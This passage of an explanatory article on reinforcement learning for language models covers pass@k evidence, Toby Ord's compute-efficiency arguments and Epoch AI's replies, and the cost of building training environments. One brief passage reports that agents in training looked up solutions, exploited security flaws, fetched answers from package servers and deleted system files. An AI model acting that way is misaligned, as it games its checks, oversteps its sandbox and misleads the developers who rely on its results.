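with α above 1. With α = 2, a move that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. The order of the moves never changes. For a model with 50 million parameters, the best fit after 750 RL steps was α = 1.35, so RL did sharpen the policy on average. But this formula accounted for only about 17% of the difference between the policies before and after RL.

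The rest depended on the puzzle's difficulty. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. It also more often reinforced a wrong move that was already the model's top choice, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. In one very hard position, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move, and the correct move became its top choice only during RL.

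The wrong moves help explain why RL improved pass@1 much more than pass@16 in these experiments. A move with a probability just below 5% would also appear in 16 attempts more often than not, so making it more likely does little for pass@16. The model's written analysis improved mainly because it considered more and better candidate moves. It looked no further ahead, and it still rarely found four-move solutions in full.

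### Effects on other subjects

If RL changes which strategies a model prefers, training on one subject should also affect others. Cheng and colleagues tested this on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. After RL on the same mathematics problems, Qwen improved on eight benchmarks and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. On a planning test, Qwen rose from 54.3% to 66.1% while Gemma fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. On tool use, Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6% while Qwen fell.

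Adding coding problems to the training raised Qwen's programming scores. It also raised the AIME 2024 score from 33.1% to 46.2%, even though mathematics made up a smaller share of the training. There was only one run of each kind, so it is hard to say how reliable that benefit is.

Some apparent transfer probably has little to do with reasoning. Qwen's score on CoQA, a test of simple questions about a passage, rose from 11.8% to 53.6% after training on mathematics alone. Base models often fail such tests because they don't answer in the expected format, and RL on any subject with a strict grader may correct that.

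Supervised fine-tuning harmed performance on other tasks more than RL did in the same experiments. The team trained both models on 40,000 worked solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. Qwen's AIME 2024 score rose to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% after RL on mathematics, but Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 other benchmarks and Gemma got worse on all 14. Qwen's tool-use score fell from 30.9% to 4.1%.

One reason may be that RL reinforces any method that earns a reward, including those the model already prefers, while fine-tuning reinforces only the method in the example. Imitating a teacher with unfamiliar methods would then disrupt the model more, which would fit the worse result for Gemma, whose teacher comes from a different model family. But the fine-tuning also used a learning rate fifty times as high as the RL did, and the fine-tuned models scored exactly zero on some tests, which suggests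 they failed to give an answer in the required form. The comparison covers only these two training setups, and a model fine-tuned at a lower learning rate might forget much less.

Fine-tuning can also add abilities that RL fails to produce, because the examples may contain solutions the model would almost never write itself. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of another 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics dataset, one with fine-tuning and one with RL. On the Minerva benchmark, the RL version scored higher with one attempt, 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned version reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the RL version 55.2%.

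### Long agent tasks

Most of these experiments use problems that a model answers in one go. An agent takes many steps, and over a long task, small gains in the reliability of each step can look like a new ability. Suppose a task has 200 steps and every one must go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 1.4 billion attempts, so no practical test would record a success. At 98% per step, it finishes 1.8% of the time and has a 68% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. By the pass@k test, the second model can do something the first cannot, although it has the same skills and only makes fewer mistakes.

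Real agents can also notice and correct their mistakes, and RL seems to help especially with that. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that RL-trained agents beat their base models at every number of attempts tested, on tasks such as writing code over several rounds and querying databases. They then put a 4-billion-parameter model and its RL-trained version in identical situations and compared their next steps. The trained version made the better choice in only 46.8% of situations in the coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a navigation game. After the researchers inserted an error, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained version completed 38.5% of coding tasks after an inserted error, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

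The advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when the agents could take only a few turns. Recovering from mistakes takes turns, so an agent trained this way may be a poor choice where mistakes can't be undone. Because the number of turns affects the result, researchers who test agents over many attempts also have to specify how many turns each attempt gets.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, vary both the number of attempts and the number of search rounds. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, then gave it 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. Some questions require two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Of 100 such questions, the RL-trained agent solved five that the base model never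 solved, and failed one that the base model did solve. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what agents can do, but a five-to-one split could easily arise by chance. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the agent solved three that the base model never solved and failed three that it did.

Their comparison with fine-tuning is more convincing. A model fine-tuned on worked examples for the same 200 training questions did worse than the base model on the two-search questions. The RL-trained agent solved nine that the fine-tuned model never solved, and the fine-tuned model solved only one that the agent never did. Fine-tuning had increased coverage in the mathematics experiments, so its effect evidently depends on the examples. Here, the researchers built the examples from the dataset's annotations, and the model may have learned to copy a fixed search pattern.

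*KARL* (2026) describes another search agent, which after three rounds of RL did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. This is a large gain in efficiency but weaker evidence of new abilities. In mathematics, base models often needed dozens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so sixteen may be too few to show what this base model can do.

A mathematical proof that an AI system found in 2026 would be evidence about whether RL teaches new abilities only if the system's developer described the training and gave the base model, before RL, a comparable number of attempts. Even if the proof is new to mathematics, the base model might have found it without RL, though very rarely.

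## Is RL an inefficient way to spend compute?

A developer can spend extra compute on RL, on pretraining, or on letting the finished model think for longer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in 2025 that RL compares badly with the other two. He reasoned that a reward carries little information, and that scores rose slowly with RL compute on charts OpenAI published.

### How much information is in a reward?

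Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how many bits of information pretraining and RL offer per token. A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 tokens, so a model that knows nothing gains about 16 bits from seeing which one comes next. A model that knows only how common each token is gains about 11. Late in pretraining, the model can often guess the next token, so it gains less, about 3 bits by Ord's estimate.

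Even 3 bits per token may be too high. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a typical loss of about 1 bit per token. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's code converts to 1.3 bits. Ord checks his figure by dividing the size of GPT-4's weights by the number of tokens it trained on, which also gives 3, but that calculation counts the roughly 30 bits of storage each parameter takes up. Research that Schulman cites found that networks store about 2 bits of information per parameter, which would give 0.2 bits per token. These corrections make pretraining look less informative, but not nearly enough to close the gap with RL.

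In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the information in one rollout depends on the success rate, p:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, each rollout provides 1 bit, the maximum. At 1%, a success is surprising and provides 6.6 bits, but the other 99% of rollouts fail, as expected, and provide only about 0.015 bits each, so the average is 0.08 bits. If a rollout has 16,000 tokens, RL provides about 0.00006 bits per token at a 50% success rate and 0.000005 at 1%. Pretraining at 1 bit per token provides 16,000 and 200,000 times as much, respectively.

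Agent tasks provide even less information per token. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test suites, and Ord guesses that about a million of those were output. A rollout with a million output tokens would provide at most a millionth of a bit per output token.

DeepSeek's published figures allow the same comparison for a real training run. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, in roughly 100,000 GPU-hours, which is at most about 53 bits per GPU-hour. Pretraining the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, at 1 bit each, provided about 5.6 million bits per GPU-hour, roughly 100,000 times as many. Yet the RL run produced a large gain in mathematics, which nobody could have predicted from the number of bits alone.

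The count is sound, and Schulman gives a short proof of it for policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. Each update is a direction multiplied by an advantage. The direction comes from the model's own text, so it can be calculated without a grader. Only the advantage depends on the task, so an update can't carry more information about the task than the advantage does, however many weights it changes. The proof doesn't cover methods that also train the model to predict the environment's response, such as the output of a command. A model trained that way could learn much more from the same rollout.

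If RL provides few bits, a model should need few trainable weights to absorb them. Schulman's team also tested this prediction, using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. On the MATH dataset, about 10,000 problems with 32 samples each gave at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million weights, and it did as well as training the whole model.

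### Are RL's few bits worth more?

Ord accepts that bits differ in value. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth little. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops this point into a fuller reply. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular task. For that task, most of what pretraining teaches is noise, whereas all the information in the reward is about success.

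The post, which describes itself as speculative, offers two observations in support. First, RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred or thousand steps. Second, fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than RL, even though fine-tuning has a target for every token. The second observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those answers and so learns nothing new from their wording. The only new information is which answers passed, and RL uses that too.

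*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. The team compressed LoRA until only a handful of numbers were trainable, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school word problems from GSM8K. With 13 trainable numbers, 26 bytes in all, RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and fine-tuning 84%. The team argues that fine-tuning does worse because the model has to learn the wording of the solutions along with the method, whereas in RL, features of an answer that don't affect the reward cancel out over many samples.

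However, much of the 15-point gain in the first set-up may have come from answering in the expected format. In a second set-up in the same paper, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised that only to 91.8%. The second set-up also covers harder tests. Averaged over six benchmarks, the score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% when the whole model was trainable, so the 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, gave about two-thirds of the improvement. Twenty-six bytes can't hold much mathematics, but they can push the model slightly towards things it already knew how to do. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

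This suggests that RL's low information rate does little harm when the base model is already close to succeeding, but matters far more when it is a long way off. With a success rate of one in a million, the average rollout provides about 0.00002 bits, nearly 4,000 times less than at 1%. A model could not learn English from right-or-wrong rewards, for example. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* therefore agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining must first bring the success rate to a reasonable level. By its account, this is why developers now put so much work into mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on material that resembles the tasks RL will use.

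### Getting more out of each rollout

A developer can choose tasks with a success rate nearer 50%. Going from 1% to 50% makes each rollout about 12 times as informative, which helps but is small compared with a gap of 16,000 times or more. Staying near 50% also isn't always possible, because many practical uses need reliability above 99%. At a 99% success rate, a rollout provides only 0.08 bits, the same as at 1%.

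A grader can also give partial credit, and a score can carry more than the 1 bit in a pass or fail. Ord points out that a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Even all 32 would be only 0.002 bits per token over a 16,000-token rollout.

Richer rewards can still make a practical difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool, and compared three rewards. One gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer. The other two gave partial credit for overlapping words, and one of these also rewarded correct format. The exact-match reward performed worst in all three repetitions, even when the test counted only exact matches. A likely reason is that when every answer in a group is wrong,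 partial credit still separates the near misses from the rest. The paper proposes a similar explanation but doesn't establish it, and the result covers only one small model and one training set.

Feedback on individual steps could raise the limit much further, since the information could then grow with the length of the rollout. AlphaGo Zero's search provided this kind of feedback. For most work that language models do, nobody has an equally reliable source of step-by-step feedback.

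### Does less information mean narrower learning?

Ord suggests that RL succeeds despite the low bit count because the shortage of information limits how broadly a model learns. RL can take a system far beyond human level in one game, but DeepMind found that training its Atari agent on one game usually made it worse at learning another. Pretraining on text, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised even their developers. Ord expects RL to produce fewer such surprises and to weaken the link between a model's benchmark scores and its general ability.

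*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* largely agrees that RL produces uneven abilities, but doubts that pretraining generalises any further than RL does. On this view, pretraining only seems to generalise further because predicting text involves practising an enormous number of small tasks. If so, RL on a wide enough range of tasks should also produce broad ability.

The experiments in the previous section, in which RL on mathematics improved some other skills and harmed others, fit both views. But they trained models on only one or two subjects, so they provide little evidence about RL on hundreds of subjects.

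### Reading the slopes of two charts

Ord's second argument starts from two graphs in OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Both plot o1's accuracy on AIME, with one attempt per problem, against compute on a logarithmic scale. The left graph varies the compute used for RL, and the right graph varies the compute used to think about each problem. Accuracy rises steadily in both. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduces a later version with relative values, which shows that each graph covers about a hundredfold increase in compute.

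The first estimate takes three steps:

- A hundredfold increase in thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase.
- A hundredfold increase in RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.
- At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 60 / 16.5 = 3.6 tenfold increases in RL compute, or a factor of about 4,300.

Ord treats the slope for RL as exactly half the slope for thinking, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain. 10,000 times as much RL would therefore help about as much as 100 times as much thinking, and 10 times as much RL would help about as much as 3 times as much thinking.

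A chart from the launch of o3 supports this. On another version of AIME, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, first in o1's training and then in o3's. At that rate of 15.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times as much RL compute. Ord also finds that a hundredfold increase in inference compute gives roughly the same climb from 20% to 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME-style problems and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, though some combinations of model and benchmark do worse.

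He then checks the exchange rate another way. OpenAI's charts show o3 matching o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as expected if o3 had ten times as much RL, though other changes between the two models may explain part of the reduction. GPT-5 in turn matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on software tasks and science questions, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL. This second comparison is weaker evidence because OpenAI hasn't said how much RL GPT-5 had, so the tenfold increase is only an assumption.

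Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, says the slopes are interesting but the data are too thin for strong conclusions. Ord's estimate uses a few data points from one company, on one kind of mathematics test. The reply also notes that the compute axes have no numbers, though the labelled version of the chart largely fixes this.

A more serious objection is that the slope can change. Epoch AI points to the ScaleRL experiments, in which the better recipe rose more than twice as steeply as ordinary GRPO on comparable tests. Those runs used far less compute than o1 or o3, and a slope measured on the middle of one S-curve may not carry over to another. Still, the comparison shows that the slope depends partly on the training method. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to optimise RL compute at the time of o1, when it was a tiny part of the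 budget, and that better tasks have probably improved returns since.

### From 10,000 to a million

Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 increased pretraining compute about 100-fold. He estimates that matching one of these steps would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so matching a step with RL alone would take six, or a millionfold increase in compute.

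The figure of 1,000 is the weakest part of Ord's argument. One of the two sources he cites for it, Jones's study of the board game Hex, found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training would replace about 225 times as much search (15 × 15), not 1,000.

The other source, Epoch AI's 2023 report *Trading off compute in training and inference* by Villalobos and Atkinson, found that the rate varied by technique and subject. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, is that reducing either training or inference compute by a factor of about ten requires increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. This is too vague to rule out either 225 or 1,000.

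MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from AI, published newer data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Models trained with ten times as much compute needed about 111,000, a reduction by a factor of 14, which is close to the result for Hex.

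Ord himself gave a wider range in an earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, on the website of the research organisation Forethought. There, ten times as much inference was worth between about 3 and 10 times as much pretraining. Because RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, any error in this step doubles on a logarithmic scale:

| Inference that replaces 10 times the training | Inference equal to 100 times the pretraining | RL equal to 100 times the pretraining |
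|---|---|---|
| 10 times (one end of Ord's earlier range) | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 15 times (Hex) | 225 times | about 50,000 times |
| 32 times (Ord's estimate) | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 100 times (other end of the range) | 10,000 times | 100,000,000 times |

Ord calculates that a millionfold increase over Grok 4 would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs that xAI used with five data centres the size of the original, and running them on five years of the world's electricity. The Hex figure would mean replacing each GPU with a quarter of a data centre. That is still absurd, so the doubtful exchange rate hardly affects the conclusion.

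The estimate depends heavily on the slope. If RL were as steep as inference, a GPT-sized jump would take 225 times as much RL compute using the Hex figure, or 1,000 times using Ord's own. Those increases are enormous but not physically absurd. Matching inference would mean doubling the slope, which is about the difference Epoch AI sees between GRPO and ScaleRL.

All of this also assumes that the lines stay straight, but Ord says they are presumably the middle of S-curves. Once a curve flattens, even a millionfold increase in compute would add little on the same tasks, though a new set of harder tasks would start another curve.

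### Why might the slope be half?

Ord writes that the poor slope fits his information argument. One commenter on the post objected that a constant handicap can't produce a shallower slope. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for every gain, its curve on a logarithmic axis would shift to the right but rise just as steeply. The curve would be flatter only if the handicap grew during training.

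Ord accepted this and suggested how it might grow. DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows the average answer lengthening roughly in a straight line during RL, from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. Suppose that length is proportional to the number of steps so far, n. Total compute, C, is then the sum of all those growing lengths, so it grows with n², and

log n = ½ log C

A hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises in proportion to the log of the number of steps, it rises half as fast against the log of compute as it would if rollouts stayed the same length.

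This would account for a factor of two, but it doesn't fully explain the gap between RL and inference. It doesn't show that RL with rollouts of constant length would match the inference slope, and Ord called some of his assumptions fairly big. It does suggest keeping rollouts from growing unless the task needs longer ones, as long agent tasks do.

The commenter also expected improvement from more training tasks. While RL was cheap, companies could increase compute much faster than they could write new tasks, so models practised the same problems too often. Once compute becomes the larger expense, it makes sense to spend more on tasks as well. The commenter guessed that RL would end up needing 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, so matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in RL. Ord's figures imply three times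 as many tenfold increases as pretraining.

### What does ten times as much RL cost?

Ord doesn't say that RL has been a bad investment so far. It was cheap because it started from almost nothing. If pretraining costs 1 unit, multiplying RL compute by ten has these effects on the total:

| RL before | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
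| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

In the first row, the developer pays 9% more for training. By Ord's exchange rate, getting the same improvement from longer thinking would triple the cost of every answer. RL was even more efficient when first applied. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that early reasoning models improved on three benchmarks about as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute, though part of that improvement came from longer thinking.

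In the third row, RL costs as much as pretraining, so scaling it further is no longer cheap. Ord estimates that by November 2025 RL compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He thought that xAI had reached the third row with Grok 4 and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close. Another tenfold or hundredfold increase might still give a jump or two in reasoning ability, but he expected cheap RL scaling to end there.

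Even with a 5.5-fold increase in training compute, scaling RL can still use less compute overall than tripling the length of every answer. If one unit is the compute used for pretraining, going from 1 unit of RL to 10 adds 9 units, once. Tripling answer length adds twice the compute originally needed to run the model over its whole life. RL therefore uses less as long as running the model would otherwise take more than 4.5 times as much compute as pretraining it. Ord says that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so a very popular model might meet this condition. The next tenfold increase in RL would add 90 units, so the model would have to be used ten times as heavily.

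### Better training or longer thinking?

More RL and longer thinking tend to come together, and Ord argues that most of the benefit has come from the longer thinking. To support this, he uses Ho and Berg's data on scores and answer lengths to compare Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which added extended thinking. He assumes that both models came from the same base model.

Claude 3.7's score rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Claude 3.6 falls a little below that line. The vertical gap is how much better 3.7 would do with answers of the same length, and Ord credits this part of the gain to RL. The rest comes from answers up to 30 times as long.

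| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

By Ord's account, Ho and Berg credited RL with about half of the gain because they compared 3.6 to 3.7 with thinking switched off. Even in that mode, 3.7's outputs were about twice as long as 3.6's, so some of the gain they credited to RL came from length. Ord's method corrects for this. Its main weakness is that it uses a straight line, which can't continue down to zero. He says an S-curve would give RL a larger share on Mock AIME, but still a clear minority of the gain.

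The split is a good guide to costs, because users have to pay for the longer answers every time they want the full improvement. But it understates RL's role in causing the improvement, because the extra compute would have achieved much less without RL. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 9.3% of AIME 2024 problems with one answer each and 13.4% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. o1 solved 74.4% with a single answer. Using 64 times as much compute raised GPT-4o's score by only about four points, since it hadn't learned to do anything useful with the extra compute. Writing many separate answers isn't the same as writing one long one, but it was a way for GPT-4o to use more compute.

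*T1* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL and, at different points in a single training run, tested it on AIME 2024 with different limits on answer length. The more RL steps the model had completed, the more it gained from a higher limit. If RL raises scores and also increases the gain from more inference compute, no fixed exchange rate between RL and inference compute can hold for long. Ord's rate would then describe how o1 and o3 happened to combine them.

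Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL's gains come largely through longer outputs, because harder tasks often need more steps and RL doesn't seem to fit more steps into each token. It also agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, doing so is often more efficient than RL. But RL also lets models do tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of thinking, including many of METR's, and for those tasks there is no equivalent amount of inference to compare RL with.

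### Will longer thinking stay expensive?

If progress depends on longer answers, Ord expects the cost of each use to keep rising, and more customers don't help because each one adds to the total cost. Epoch AI's main reply is that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Using other evidence as well, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

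At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer, like the one for Claude 3.7, would disappear in about one and a half to two years. Costs are falling because of smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, faster software, cheaper chips and reasoning that takes fewer words. Some of the fall may also come from companies cutting their margins. Gundlach and colleagues, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and found that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of about 3 a year.

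Epoch AI lists reasons the trend might slow. Below some size, a model may not work well as a general agent, however good its teacher. Small models trained by imitation also tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the measured price of an ability may fall faster than the true price.

Supply is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Greater efficiency would therefore account for a factor of about 1.8.

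The newest abilities would still be expensive when they first appear. In Epoch AI's example, having the first capable AI reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model might cost $50,000. With prices falling tenfold a year, the same job would cost $500 two years later, but by then developers would be selling something harder at the higher price. Ord worries about who would pay that first price. In the discussion of his post, he put a typical subscription at about $1 a day, so a thousandfold increase in inference would cost a subscriber about $1,000 a day. At Epoch AI's rate, the price would take three to four years to fall back to $1. Businesses may buy sooner, because they can compare the price with what they would pay a person to do the same work.

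## Where do the tasks and rewards come from?

Extra RL compute is useful only if a developer has enough suitable tasks to run it on. Pretraining uses text that people wrote for other reasons, but RL needs environments, and someone has to build almost all of them specifically for RL.

### Building one task

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) describes in full a small office task, booking treatments at a day spa. Prime Intellect, which makes tools for RL training, had a language model write the task, but a person writing it would have to produce the same parts.

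The first part is a realistic request. A customer called Sarah asks for a Swedish massage and tells the agent to pick any available therapist who does massage and book the appointment.

The agent also needs a sandbox, a closed copy of the software in which mistakes do no harm. For the spa, the sandbox is a small database of services, therapists and appointments, with three functions for reading the lists and making a booking. A coding task needs a repository and everything needed to run it, which is harder to seal off. Barber and Denain heard of models that looked up the solution online or found it in later versions of the repository. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws, got answers from servers that supply software packages, and sometimes deleted the system files they depended on.

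The grader for Sarah's request is a short function that returns 1 if she has a booking for the right service and 0 if she doesn't. Prime Intellect checks that it returns 0 before the agent acts and 1 after a reference solution is replayed. These checks catch a broken grader but not one that is too lenient. The published function would give full marks to an agent that booked the right service and also booked Sarah a facial she didn't want, because it only looks for one matching appointment.

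The last requirement is the right difficulty. GPT-5-mini, the model used for calibration, solved Sarah's request every time, so a model of that strength would learn nothing from it. The task-writing model therefore produced four harder versions:

| Version | Database entries | Solved by GPT-5-mini | Solved by GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 26 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 97 | 55% | 66% |
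| 4 | 122 | 35% | 10% |
| 5 | 184 | 20% | 22% |

In version 5, a pregnant customer with a budget of $210 wants a soft-pressure massage. The spa offers a "Prenatal Massage", but the database lists its pressure as medium. GLM-5.1 usually booked it anyway, though the right choice was the Couples Massage. GLM-5.1 is the stronger model overall, yet it did much worse than GPT-5-mini on version 4. Developers therefore have to measure difficulty on the model they intend to train.

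Small mistakes can spoil a task. Prime Intellect's description of version 3 gives the budget as $195, but in the customer's message it is $200. If the grader used the lower figure, it would fail an agent that spent $198, which is within the customer's budget.

### What AI companies buy

Barber and Denain's interviews, from early 2026, covered environment start-ups, leading AI companies and smaller developers. They give the best public picture of prices:

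| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |

Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. A copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, so even an expensive copy may add only about $1,000 to the cost of each task.

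Mathematics and coding came first because their answers are easy to check. By the time of the interviews, demand was growing quickly for office work, such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. Investors have followed this demand. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a start-up that simulates whole jobs. The data supplier Scale AI said that RL made up more than half of its training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

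Total spending is less clear. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 environment companies and reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, which at $20,000 each would come to several million dollars. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, put Anthropic's actual spending with coding and computer-use suppliers at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even with that growth, it would probably be well below $1 billion, though Wing's figure excludes other suppliers and Anthropic's own staff.

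The supplier Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. This revenue came from all kinds of training data and evaluation, and Mercor didn't buy the environment builder Deeptune until July, so the total is a poor guide to spending on environments alone. Compute costs far more in any case. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026.

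Several interviewees said that the hard part is producing more tasks without lowering their quality. Finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work, and contractors may secretly use a language model to do the work. One researcher complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. These faults are easy to miss in a finished task, so someone has to attempt it, look for shortcuts, fix the grader and try again, often many times. A task that no model ever solves may be very hard or impossible, so one founder wanted a second person to solve such tasks without seeing the answer.

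Published benchmarks have the same problem, even though they are carefully built and widely used. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) audited 267 tasks from well-known agent benchmarks and confirmed faults in the graders or answer keys of 45. All 37 tasks from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench, had to be removed, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

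### How much is a good task worth?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that AI companies should pay much more for each task. The three work at Mechanize, which builds environments and would benefit if they did. Their estimate starts from the compute used on one task:

- Attempts at leading companies' RL tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI had observed, they would reach 500,000 within a year.
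- xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, so one attempt would cost $7.50.
- With 64 attempts per task, a training run would spend 64 × $7.50 = $480 on each task.
- A developer reuses a task in several experiments and training runs. Five uses would bring the total to $2,400.

A company that pays $100 for a task and then spends $2,400 training on it risks wasting most of the money if the task is poor. Erdil and colleagues therefore predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. About half a year later, Barber and Denain found that prices were still usually $200 to $2,000 per task.

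Each input to the estimate is debatable. Erdil and colleagues take their figure of 64 attempts per problem from DeepSeek-R1, but R1-Zero used 16, which would cut the total to $600. The price of Grok 4 includes xAI's margin, so it overstates what the compute cost to supply, though it does measure what xAI could have earned by selling that compute if there were buyers. The estimate also doesn't show how much to spend on a task, because that depends on how much better a $2,000 task is than a $200 one, and Erdil and colleagues offer no data on this.

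Ryan Greenblatt gives lower figures in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He estimates that a long attempt costs $0.10 to $1 and that each task takes 100 to 1,000 attempts, so training on one hard software task would cost between $10 and $1,000. He agrees that spending a similar order of magnitude on the task itself could be reasonable. A budget of $1 billion would buy a million tasks at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000.

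Greenblatt wrote the post to answer a popular prediction that progress would jump once companies got good environments, because they had scaled up RL compute using poor ones. He expects better environments to matter a lot but doubts that they will push progress above its existing trend. Companies were already improving their environments in 2024 and 2025, so those improvements are part of the trend that people extrapolate. Any extra effort a company now puts into environments comes out of other work that was probably almost as useful. He allows that environments could be a much better use of resources than anything else, but saw little public evidence for it.

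### Work without an exact check

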